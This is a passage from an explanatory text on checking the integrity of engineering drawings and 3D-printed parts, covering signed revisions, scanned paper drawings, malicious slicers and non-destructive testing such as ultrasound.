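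A separate check is to compare related measurements, as in an audit of pump records. Suppose 2 kilograms of water pass through the exchanger each second and warm by 5°C. Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, so the water absorbs 2 × 4,200 × 5 = 42,000 watts. If the wall readings add up to 60,000 watts, at least one measurement is wrong, even if every signature is valid.

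### Scans, old revisions and faulty converters

Many workshops still use paper. If a mechanic photographs a signed drawing and attaches the photo to a question, the photo has no signature, and its hash is no use because two photos of the same sheet always differ. The drawing could carry a printed code with its number and revision, so that a program can fetch the signed original. The program must then give the model the original instead of the photo, because a forger could copy a genuine code onto an altered drawing. For old drawings that exist only on paper, someone has to compare the scan with the sheet and sign the scan, and that signature shows only who made the comparison.

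A signature also stays valid after the design becomes obsolete. Suppose a company replaces revision B of a bracket with revision C because B cracked in service. An attacker who can't forge a signature could still supply revision B, and it would pass the signature check. The release register prevents this if the company signs and dates it, so that nobody can substitute an old register too. The register also has to show which revision belongs to which machine, because a mechanic repairing an older machine may need revision B of another part if revision C doesn't fit.

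Converters can also introduce faults. Beckwith and colleagues note that an attacker could use a malicious slicer to alter a toolpath. The manufacturer's system would then sign the wrong toolpath, and running the same slicer again would repeat the fault. A different slicer would write different commands, so an inspector would have to reconstruct the shape from each toolpath and check that the two match within a tolerance. Beckwith and colleagues describe reconstruction as difficult and computationally demanding, so it is more suitable for a few critical parts than for every print.

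Tampering is hardest to catch when it happens on the designer's own computer. If the attacker in the propeller experiment had broken into that computer instead, the designer might have signed the weakened propeller without noticing. All the later signatures and hashes would then match. A second engineer could check the design on another computer before adding their own signature, but a small gap inside a solid part is easy to overlook.

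The manufacturer can also test the finished part. Belikovetsky and colleagues say that manufacturers usually examine working 3D-printed parts without damaging them, for example with ultrasound. A scan could reveal a gap inside a propeller even if every file and signature matched, as long as the inspector knew from an independent source that the propeller should be solid.
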